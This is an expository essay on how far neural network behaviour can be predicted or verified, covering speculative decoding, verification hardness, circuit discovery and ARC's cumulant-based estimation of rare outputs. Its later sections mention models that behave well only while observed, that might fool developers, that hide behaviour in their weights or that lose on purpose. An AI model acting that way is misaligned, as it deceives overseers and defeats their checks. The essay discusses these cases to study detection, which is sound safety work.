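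The theorems apply less directly to actual language models. They assume a memory that can grow without limit, while real models have a maximum text length and fixed precision. I don't think this difference matters much on its own, since laptops also have finite memory and their programs can still be hard to predict. A bigger limitation is that the proofs use weights chosen by hand to carry out a particular simulation, so they show that such weights exist but not that training produces them.

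Predicting the constructions can also take far less computation than running them. When a transformer writes 10,000 tokens to simulate 10,000 steps of a Turing machine, standard attention compares about 50 million pairs of tokens. Anyone who knows which machine it is simulating can instead run that machine directly for 10,000 steps. The same can be true when a real model does arithmetic. It may write hundreds of tokens to work out 4,817 × 2,963, but a pocket calculator gives 14,272,771 at once. If the model is reliable at multiplication, that is an excellent prediction of its final answer, and it fails only when the model's answer is wrong.

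### Small models that guess a large model's tokens

Ordinary text offers cheaper predictions too. In Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, an interview, Wolfram says that large language models have shown language to be easier to predict than people thought. The same seems to be true of the models' own output. Engineers exploit this every day with a technique called speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) describe in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*:

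1. A small, fast "draft" model guesses the next few tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all the guesses together in one forward pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position.
3. The program keeps the guesses up to the first one that fails a test against the large model's probabilities, and replaces that one with a token from the large model.
4. The draft model continues from there.

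At temperature 0, the program accepts a guess only if it is the large model's top token. With random sampling, acceptance depends on both models' probabilities. Suppose the large model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, as in the earlier example, while the draft model gives them 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The draft model proposes "all" too often, so the program accepts it only 0.44/0.60, or 73%, of the time. It always accepts the other three words. This rejects 16% of all proposals, and in those cases the program picks "the" or "that" in proportion to how much the draft model underestimated them, which is 0.13 and 0.03. The word "the" then appears with probability 0.20 + 0.13 = 0.33, and the other words also match the large model's probabilities. In exact arithmetic, the method therefore leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged however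 bad the draft model is, although bad guesses waste time.

In this example the program accepts 84% of guesses. Acceptance rates in practice can be similar. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a small added module that guesses one extra token. Across different topics, 85% to 90% of its guesses were accepted, which let the model produce tokens 1.8 times as fast. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) report speed-ups of up to 6.5 times in *EAGLE-3*. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, each pass of the large model yielded about six tokens on a conversation test, and generation was about 4.4 times as fast. Their method checks a branching set of alternative guesses, so six tokens per pass does not mean that a single sequence of guesses was right for that long.

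In speculative decoding, the large model still processes every token in the answer, as well as the rejected guesses, so the method doesn't avoid running the large model. It saves time because graphics processors spend much of each pass fetching weights from memory, and one fetch can serve several tokens. The gain is smaller on a busy server, which already shares each fetch among many users. Li and colleagues measured a 38% increase in total output when a server handled 64 requests at once. The accepted guesses matter for prediction because they show that a method using much less computation often gives the same next token as the large model.

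These draft models also rely on the large model. Both of the recent methods read some of its activations from the text so far, and after every mistake it supplies the correct token before the guessing continues. Without these corrections, a predictor with 90% accuracy per token would have about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of getting a whole 300-token answer right. Its answer might still mean the same thing, but the acceptance rate does not measure that.

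The average can also hide errors on the tokens that matter most. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word or the closing bracket in a line of code. A predictor can get all of those right and still miss the one token that turns "safe" into "unsafe", or that names the file an agent is about to delete. In the software-repair runs described earlier, a small difference in wording was enough to determine whether a run succeeded.

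A draft model can also have a high acceptance rate and still miss rare behaviour. If a large model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, and all answers are equally long, missing every token of the dangerous ones would lower the draft model's acceptance rate by only 0.01 percentage points. *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (Wolfram, 2026) gives an extreme example, a small Turing machine that adds 1 to every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Someone who predicted that it would always add 1 would have been right for every number before 63. Calculating how often a network does something rare, without waiting for it to happen in a sample, needs different methods.

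### Forecasts that the network can read

In one situation, described by the philosopher Michael Scriven in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), prediction fails no matter how much work the predictor does. If someone is set on doing the opposite of whatever you predict, any prediction you tell them will be wrong, even if their behaviour is completely determined and you know everything about them.

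A tiny network can do the same. Let its only input be a forecast p, where 1 means "the network will answer yes" and 0 means "the network will answer no". It computes

y = ReLU(1 - p)

and answers yes if y is above 0.5, and no otherwise. If the forecast is yes, then y is 0 and the network answers no. If the forecast is no, then y is 1 and it answers yes. Both possible forecasts are false, although the network has just one unit and we know all its weights.

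The forecaster fails only because the forecast is part of the network's input, and no forecast matches the output it produces. The cause isn't a lack of knowledge or computing power, since a second observer who sees the forecast can predict the output with a single subtraction.

Scriven thought that keeping the prediction secret might not help, since a clever enough person could work out what the predictor would say and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that this requires both sides to have enough time to finish their calculations. If a forecaster works by running a network that contains a copy of the forecaster, each calculation includes the other and neither can finish. But a single forward pass has a fixed amount of computation, so it cannot contain a complete copy of a forecaster that does more work than that. The forecaster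 can then run the network to the end and keep the result secret.

Some forecasts also stay correct after they are announced. Herbert Simon (1954) studied published election polls, which may change how people vote, and showed that if the vote changes smoothly with the published figure, at least one figure will match the result. In the tiny network, a forecast of 0.5 for the number y produces a y of exactly 0.5. Any network that turns a forecast between 0 and 1 into an output between 0 and 1 without jumps has at least one such forecast. The yes-or-no answer has none because it jumps at 0.5. If the network instead answered yes at random with probability y, the announcement "yes, with probability 0.5" would be correct.

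The paradox therefore shows that no forecaster can give every possible network a definite prediction of its behaviour and always be right. Forecasts can still be accurate if the network doesn't see them, or sees them but doesn't act to contradict them. A developer who tests a copy of a model in a sealed environment can avoid the problem by keeping the results out of the original's prompt.

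## Whether the weights can guarantee behaviour on every input

A forecast covers one run, but a developer may need a guarantee that a network will never produce a certain output. A verifier should return "unsafe" if any allowed input leads to a forbidden output, and "safe" otherwise.

Before anyone can prove a property, they have to state it mathematically. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a network. Properties that compare outputs with each other are easier to state. For example, a small change to an image should not change its label, and a credit decision should not depend on a sensitive characteristic of the applicant. "Never helps with a cyberattack" has no mathematical definition. A developer could have a second network judge a language model's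 answers, but then the proof would only cover what the second network classifies as help.

Even a precise property can be expensive to check. Bollig gives an example of a small network whose purpose is not obvious from its weights:

h1 = ReLU(0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2)

h2 = ReLU(1.13·x2 - 0.1·x1)

h3 = ReLU(1.03·x1 - 1.03·x2)

y = 0.24·h1 + 0.84·h2 + 0.97·h3 + 0.07

The network outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9), and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it seems to output roughly the larger input. Suppose we want to know whether its output y is always within 0.1 of the larger input when both inputs are between 0 and 10.

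Each ReLU either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once we fix which units output zero, the whole network is a single weighted sum, and its largest error must be at a corner of the region where that combination occurs. Only three combinations matter here. In two of them, the error is never more than 0.07. In the third, x1 is more than 11.3 times x2, so h2 is zero, and the error reaches 0.853 at (10, 0), where the network outputs 10.853. The network therefore doesn't stay within the tolerance on every input, but it would if the tolerance were 0.9, and these three cases would be the proof.

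A network with 300 hidden units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers try to avoid listing them by calculating bounds. In the tiny exclusive-or network from earlier, if both inputs are between 0 and 1, then h1 is between 0 and 2 and h2 is between 0 and 1, so y = h1 - 2·h2 is between -2 and 2. These bounds prove that y never exceeds 2, but not that it never exceeds 1, which we proved earlier by treating two cases separately. When a bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into the case where some unit is zero and the case where it is not, and calculates new bounds for each. This method, called branch and bound, is fast if a few splits are enough, but each additional split can double the number of cases.

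### A logic puzzle inside a network

No known method avoids this growth on every network, because a network can contain a logic puzzle. In the satisfiability problem, each variable is either true (1) or false (0). The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three conditions, and a solution must meet at least one condition in every clause. An example of a clause is "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true". A single hidden unit can check it:

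1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - (1 - x2) - x3)

The clause fails only when x1 is 0, x2 is 1 and x3 is 0. The sum inside the ReLU is then 1, so the expression equals 0. For the other seven combinations, the sum is 0 or less, so the expression equals 1.

If we build one such unit for each clause and add the results, the output is the number of clauses that the input satisfies. With 400 clauses, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the output 400. Running this network on one input takes about 2,000 operations. But if the puzzle has 100 variables, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

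If inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, this network can output 400 even when the puzzle has no solution. For example, if every variable is 0.5, the sum inside each ReLU is -0.5, so every ReLU outputs zero. We can prevent this by subtracting x - ReLU(2x - 1) from the output for each variable x. That quantity is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the output reaches 400 only at a true solution. Exact verification of ReLU networks is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability, even when the inputs are continuous. Guy Katz and colleagues proved this kind of result in 2017, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* cites it to explain why some of its verification queries run out of time.

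### What NP-hardness means at the end of 2026

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A Sudoku, for example, can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP, such as satisfiability, is NP-complete.

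NP-hardness therefore rules out a fast general method only if P and NP are different. Most computer scientists think they are, but nobody has publicly proved it. In November 2026, AI systems proved a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this result concerns calculations built from additions and multiplications, which could be much weaker than ordinary computation. He thinks a solution to P versus NP is still far off. But Basu and Sabin quote another complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson, as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". They also note that a proof of P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to be useful.

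A stronger claim common in older work, the exponential-time hypothesis, has been refuted. It held that, for some constant c above zero, satisfiability with n variables takes at least 2 to the power of cn steps in the worst case. Fortnow describes the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). An algorithm from OpenAI takes exponentially many steps, but the exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed multiple of n. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that a simpler refutation followed within a month.

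This probably helps little with verification in practice. If we use natural logarithms and ignore the unknown constant, the factor multiplying n falls only from 0.71 to 0.63 as the number of variables rises from a million to a trillion. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, because translating them into satisfiability creates too many extra variables. Translating a neural network's arithmetic would probably create too many as well.

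An "unsafe" answer to a verification problem is also easier to check than a "safe" one. It comes with a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once on that input. Confirming that a network is safe requires an argument that covers every input, and no known method keeps such arguments short for all networks.

### Texts of any length

Language models accept inputs of many different lengths, which makes verification harder still. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders that read a whole text and return a single verdict, as a spam filter does. They asked whether any text makes a given encoder accept. Many verification tasks require solving this problem. For example, to verify that an encoder accepts a text only if each key is followed by a value, one has to show that it accepts no text in which a key lacks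 a value.

| Encoder's arithmetic | Length of text | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Any the computer can carry out | At most n tokens | Decidable, but NP-complete or harder for expressive encoders |
| Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard for some families |

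In the undecidable cases, no algorithm can give the right answer for every encoder. Sälzer and colleagues proved this by building encoders that accept a text only if it describes a solution to a tiling puzzle. The solutions can be arbitrarily long, and no algorithm can tell for every such puzzle whether a solution exists.

A fixed number of bits makes the problem decidable because it limits how many positions in a text the encoder can tell apart, which has a similar effect to limiting the text's length. But the problem can still be NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. This is much worse than NP-hardness because it rules out any polynomial-time method even if P = NP. That follows from a classic theorem that NEXPTIME is strictly larger than NP.

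The NEXPTIME-hardness result applies to a family of encoders that can represent a token's position in any way. Practical models often use a repeating code for positions, and for that case Sälzer and colleagues proved only that the problem is no harder than NEXPTIME. They also note that undecidability does not rule out incomplete methods, which sometimes fail to give an answer.

### Rice's theorem

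Some writers use Rice's theorem to argue that no one can ever fully predict a neural network. For example, an essay from Noetic Engines concludes that a fully transparent and predictable artificial general intelligence is "provably, an impossibility". In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow compares neural networks to Turing machines because, for the most part, people can study either one only by looking at its inputs and outputs.

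Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. One such property is "outputs 7 for at least one input". Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but we can still prove things about a particular program. For example, the earlier argument with two cases proved that the tiny network's output never exceeds 1, and a programmer can easily prove that a program consisting of the line "print 7" outputs 7. A developer usually needs an answer about only one model.

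The theorem also assumes programs that may run forever, but a forward pass always finishes, and a deployed model has a maximum text length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of full length. A computer could in principle run the network on all of them and check every output. Sälzer and colleagues proved more generally that the problem becomes decidable for any computable encoder once the text has a maximum length.

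Nobody will ever run 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ tests, but it still matters whether the problem is decidable. No algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem, however much time it has, whereas a better algorithm or a network with a convenient structure might reduce the computation that a decidable problem requires.

Noetic Engines makes its claim only for networks capable of universal computation. An idealised agent with unlimited external storage could meet this condition, and then no procedure could answer every question about all such agents. Someone might still prove something about a particular agent. The essay recommends working on tractable problems, such as detecting particular kinds of deception, and assuming that some danger remains. That advice is sensible even if the argument from Rice's theorem fails.

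### The cost of finding a circuit

If a small circuit were responsible for a behaviour, a researcher could try to verify that circuit instead of the whole network, but someone would have to find it first. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of plain layers like those above. One problem they studied is deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are removed.

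The problem is NP-complete if the circuit only has to match the network on given inputs. We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it and the network on those inputs. If the circuit has to match on all inputs, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most theorists believe is harder than NP. Even checking a proposed circuit is then a verification problem, because we have to show that no input makes the two outputs differ.

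Researchers can therefore efficiently translate the search for a circuit that matches on given inputs into a satisfiability problem and give it to an existing solver. No efficient translation of this kind exists for a circuit that must match on all inputs, unless the two classes turn out to be equal.

Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why some circuits match a network on test data but fail on other inputs. A worst-case theorem shows that matching the network on a test set can be much easier than matching it on every input, but it cannot show why a particular circuit failed.

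Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives an example of the difference using a classifier of handwritten digits. It divides each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary on all 4.3 billion possible combinations. The classifier was a decision tree, which divides the inputs into boxes and gives one prediction for each, so Simas could compare boxes instead of checking billions of images. For a general network of logic gates, Simas proved that even checking whether one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as showing that a satisfiability puzzle has no solution.

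Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem remains hard even when the number of layers is limited. It also remains hard if we accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest possible one, or an algorithm that is right only with high probability.

Some weaker questions can be answered quickly. A "quasi-minimal" circuit reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. To find one, we put the neurons in a list and remove them from the front. The output is right with none removed, and we assume it is wrong with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron must change it from right to wrong. A search that halves the remaining range after each test finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network with a million neurons. However, the resulting circuit may contain a huge number of neurons it does not need.

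Researchers can also easily find neurons that respond strongly to one set of examples and weakly to another by running the examples and reading the activations. This does not show whether the neurons affect the output.

Many automated methods remove components one at a time and keep each removal that does little damage. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that these methods sometimes give interesting results because they are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. But the methods can easily miss a smaller circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with three components that output x2, x1 and x1, which the network combines with exclusive-or. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the result is x2. Removing any one of the three changes the output, so a one-at-a-time search keeps them all, although the first would be enough.

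### Circuits that come with a proof

For small networks, a verifier can certify that a circuit matches the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this as follows:

1. The program removes one component from the current circuit by fixing its activation at zero.
2. It places the circuit beside the full network and gives both the same input.
3. A verifier searches the allowed region for an input where their scores for the correct answer differ by more than a set tolerance.
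4. If the verifier proves that there is no such input, the component stays out. Otherwise the program puts it back and tries the next one.

The allowed region for each circuit contains every image that can be made from one of three given images by changing each pixel by no more than a small, fixed amount. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search without a verifier, checking each removal only on the three images. They then used the verifier to test whether the resulting circuits matched the network throughout the region.

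| Task | Weights in the network | Components | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Time for an ordinary circuit | Time for a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10,479 | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | about 117,000 | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |
| Small photographs | about 215,000 | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
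| Traffic signs | about 273,000 | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s |

All the certified circuits held throughout their regions, but most of the ordinary circuits failed on images almost identical to the ones used to find them. Adding a few components was enough to fix this. For handwritten digits, the certified circuits had 15.8 neurons on average, compared with 12.6 for the ordinary ones.

A language model with 70 billion weights has about 250,000 times as many as the largest of these networks. The researchers used α,β-CROWN, which they describe as the leading verifier, and took the photograph network from an annual verification competition. They gave each query 45 seconds of branch-and-bound time. Even so, between 1% and 5% of the checks on ordinary circuits ended without an answer. They acknowledge that current verification methods remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

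The regions are also small. A certificate for three pictures of a stop sign covers slight changes to their pixels, but not a fourth picture taken from another angle. It also doesn't show that the full network classifies any of the pictures correctly, since it only compares the circuit with the network. Most evidence about circuits in language models comes from tests on sampled inputs.

### Hard cases and ordinary networks

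NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method of exact verification must fail on some networks, but these might all be unusual, like the network built from a logic puzzle. Similarly, Fortnow notes that modern solvers handle many practical cases of NP-complete problems well, so he now treats a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

Training might produce networks that are easier to analyse than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods of finding circuits often disagree with each other or find circuits that do not match the network. This evidence is fairly weak, since the methods may be poor. The running times in the table are more direct evidence that verification is slow for trained networks, although they come from a single verifier and a few image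 networks.

We should also expect some questions about any very capable model to be hard. Suppose a language model has learned to check solutions to satisfiability puzzles reliably, and the allowed inputs are prompts that each contain the same difficult puzzle and a proposed solution. Asking whether any of these prompts can make the model answer "correct" is then nearly the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Better training does not make this question easier, because it makes the model a more reliable checker. Few people need a guarantee about that question, though, and we cannot tell from the worst-case theorems whether the properties they do care about are equally hard to guarantee.

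Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are also networks whose weights hide certain behaviour from every efficient inspector.

A developer can still look for guarantees that are easier to prove. One option is an incomplete verifier, which returns "safe" only when it has found a proof but may also return "unknown". Another is to restrict the allowed inputs, for example by limiting a controller to the range of readings its sensors can produce. The developer may also be able to choose a model whose structure makes proofs easier, as the decision tree did for Simas, although such a model might perform worse. If none of these options gives a proof, the developer can still try to estimate how often the forbidden output occurs, which does not require ruling it out on every input.

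## Estimating average and rare behaviour from the weights

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3·x1 + 4·x2), where x1 and x2 are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and integrating gives an average output of 5/√(2π), or about 1.995.

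This calculation uses the weights 3 and 4 without running the neuron. The usual method, random sampling, needs about 85,000 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.01, because the output has a variance of about 8.5.

Deep networks rarely have an exact formula like this. But in May 2026, Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, showed that an approximate calculation of the same kind can beat sampling if the network is wide and its weights are random.

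### Passing a distribution through the layers

Take a second neuron, ReLU(-3·x1 + 4·x2), and call the two outputs h1 and h2. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h1 - h2). We can estimate its average output in four steps:

1. Describe the first layer's weighted sums. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is (3 × -3) + (4 × 4) = 7.
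2. Account for the ReLUs. Each output has mean 1.995 and variance 8.52. Each neuron is above zero half the time, so we approximate the covariance of the outputs as 7 × ½ × ½ = 1.75. (The exact value is 1.91.)
3. Describe the next weighted sum. The mean of h1 - h2 is 0 and its variance is 8.52 + 8.52 - 2 × 1.75 = 13.54, so its standard deviation is 3.68.
4. Treat this sum as normal and use the first formula again, which gives 3.68/√(2π), or about 1.47.

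The exact answer is 3/√(2π), or about 1.20, so the estimate is 23% too high. Most of the error comes from the last step. Both hidden neurons output zero on 30% of inputs, so their difference is exactly zero that often, which would practically never happen with a normal distribution.

In a wide random network, each weighted sum combines hundreds of weakly related activations, so its distribution is close to normal and the same step introduces much less error. Wu and colleagues correct for the remaining error by tracking more numbers, called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants describe lopsidedness, including how three activations vary together. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher orders measure how far the activations are from normal.

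The method, called cumulant propagation, starts with the cumulants of the inputs and carries them through the network one layer at a time. Passing them through a weight matrix needs no approximation. At each nonlinearity, a series expansion gives approximate cumulants for the outputs, and the program drops the terms that matter least. The estimate is the mean it computes for the network's output.

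The program must choose carefully which terms to drop. The covariance between two different neurons in a layer of width n is typically about 1/√n, so its square and higher powers are small and the program can ignore them. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the layer gets wider, so Wu and colleagues handle terms that contain variances separately. When they removed this separate handling and a related correction, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

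Higher-order cumulants take more computation because there are more of them. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many are duplicates because rearranging the neurons in a cumulant doesn't change its value.

### How it compares with sampling

One forward pass through a network of width n takes about n² operations per layer. To reach an error of about ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² passes, so its total time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best version of cumulant propagation achieves the same accuracy in time of order n/ε², which is n times less. The theorem has several conditions:

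- The weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal.
- The accuracy is an average over such draws, so the method can do worse on a particular network.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- The target error ε is at most about 1/n, but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The nonlinearity is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues expect that more work would extend the proof to other functions.

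The speed-up depends on how much each higher order reduces the error relative to the work it adds. Each additional order divides the mean squared error by about n and multiplies the work by about n. For third and higher orders, the program can store the largest set of cumulants in a compressed form, which saves another factor of n.

The theorem describes the limit of infinite width, so Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks of width 256. They found the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion inputs. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer operations than sampling for the same accuracy, and in some cases over 100 times fewer. With two hidden layers, they needed around 1,000 times fewer. However, the method often took longer to run than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to code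 that nobody had seriously optimised.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinearity with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so the average output became the probability of passing the test. For events with a probability of about 2 in a million, cumulant propagation had a typical error under 30% of the true probability, using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. With the same number of operations, sampling would produce no such event 99% of the time and would then estimate the probability as zero. Cumulant propagation can do better because it calculates the shape of the whole distribution, including values too rare to appear in the samples.

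### Deeper networks

Each layer adds new approximation errors to those from earlier layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers of width n, using cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error at most proportional to (L/n)^K, and their tests roughly fit this. If K is 3, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would multiply this bound by about 500. Sampling does not get less accurate with depth, and at width 256 with eight hidden layers it was already more accurate than the fourth-order version.

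ARC then set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, to find better methods. The first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's summary written with the help of a language model, the best entries with a published explanation ran the networks on specially chosen inputs, typically 66,048 of them pointing in very evenly spaced directions. The strongest new form of cumulant propagation compressed the fourth-order cumulants. It beat the full fourth-order method with about 1/200 of the computation, but its error was still eight times that of the method using evenly spaced inputs.

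One of the leading entries combined the two approaches by using a cumulant calculation for the first nine layers to correct the averages from its runs. This reduced the final error by 17.6%. For networks this deep, calculations from the weights have so far been more useful for improving sampled estimates than for replacing them.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees an advantage only when the width is large enough for the depth. The contest's second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, had more favourable dimensions. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16, so L/n is an eighth of its first-phase value.

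### The matching sampling principle

Random networks do nothing useful, but ARC studies them because every network starts out random and because of a much more general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduces. The conjecture is that every network has an explanation of its structure, not much longer than its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time.

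In symbols, let M be a type of network and θ its weights. The input has two parts, a context c and a random part x. Write A(c) for the average output over x when the context is c, and V(c) for the variance. The conjecture is that for every M there is an estimator G such that every θ has an explanation π, whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, with three properties for every error level ε:

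1. G runs in time proportional to at most 1/ε² forward passes.
2. The average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) - A(c))² is at most ε² times the average over c of V(c).
3. G is "mechanistic", meaning that it works out its estimate from the network's structure.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the error we would expect from 1/ε² random samples. The context prevents cheating. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could just state the answer. With many possible contexts, the explanation is too short to list every answer.

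ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. Suppose a simple analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs we try. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the outputs for those 100 inputs but keep its estimate of 0 for all the others, unless its explanation of the network gave a reason to expect 1 from them too. ARC's rule is not to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, and it is meant for networks that behave well whenever their developers are observing them.

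An estimator of this kind is allowed to run the network. Suppose a network reads 100 bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation only has to show that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator can then run the network on all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average, whereas sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50% reliably. The principle is compatible with Wolfram's irreducibility because it doesn't require a shortcut for any single input.

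Good explanations should help most with rare events. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one case, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. If the conditions instead always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than this estimate. ARC hopes that an explanation of the network would let us tell which is the case.

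### Why such explanations might exist

Mathematicians often reason this way when they have no proof. For example, they estimate how common a pattern of prime numbers should be by treating events as independent, then revise the estimate if they notice a connection between the events. ARC calls an algorithm that works like this a heuristic estimator. Its answers are best guesses, and a better argument can overturn them.

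The claim that explanations exist rests on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if something happens that was extremely unlikely by a reasonable heuristic estimate, there is a reason for it. ARC gives the example of a random circuit of reversible logic gates that returns every input unchanged. If a random circuit on five bits behaves like a random shuffling of the 32 possible inputs, the chance of this is 1 in 32!, or about 1 in 10³⁵. Anyone who found such a circuit would look for a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first. The computational no-coincidence conjecture, a formal version of the principle, adds that the reason can be written as a short text that a fast program can check.

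In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, divides its research programme into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was. For a neural network, this means that a search running alongside training could build up the explanation with about as much compute as training itself. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%.

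Problems outside neural networks offer some support. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes an algorithm that estimates the number of solutions to a random satisfiability puzzle about as accurately as sampling. No fast method is known for counting the solutions of every such puzzle exactly, but the estimator only has to do well on average. ARC also roughly matched sampling when estimating the volume of a region cut out by random planes, but fell further short on matrix permanents. All three problems involve random structure, so they need no explanation and do not test the riskier bet.

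ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations, whereas most interpretability research aims for ones that people can read. An explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, and only the estimator would use it. In a discussion under *Returning to ARC*, someone asked what this would mean for a chess program. Christiano answered that an explanation should let us predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. It would not teach anyone the rules of chess. If the program sometimes lost on purpose, the estimator's output would show a lower chance of winning in those games, but it would not describe the program as trying to lose.

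### Objections

Cryptography gives one reason to doubt that behaviour can be estimated from the weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC accepts that if a network's weights hid their structure in this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. It therefore proposes watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

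If this reply is right, complete knowledge of a finished network may not be enough to estimate its behaviour. The weights and activations do not record how training produced them, so someone with only the final file could lack the information the estimator requires.

Another difficulty is that nobody has a formula for the messages people send to a chatbot, whereas Wu and colleagues chose an input distribution with a simple one. No analysis of the weights will reveal, for example, how many of those messages ask for help with homework. ARC proposes to learn the distribution from data while still analysing the network mechanistically. It argues that training may have shaped the network to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the data to do so. This argument seems reasonable for messages from ordinary users, but less so for messages that attackers choose to cause a failure. ARC has so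 far done little concrete work on the problem.

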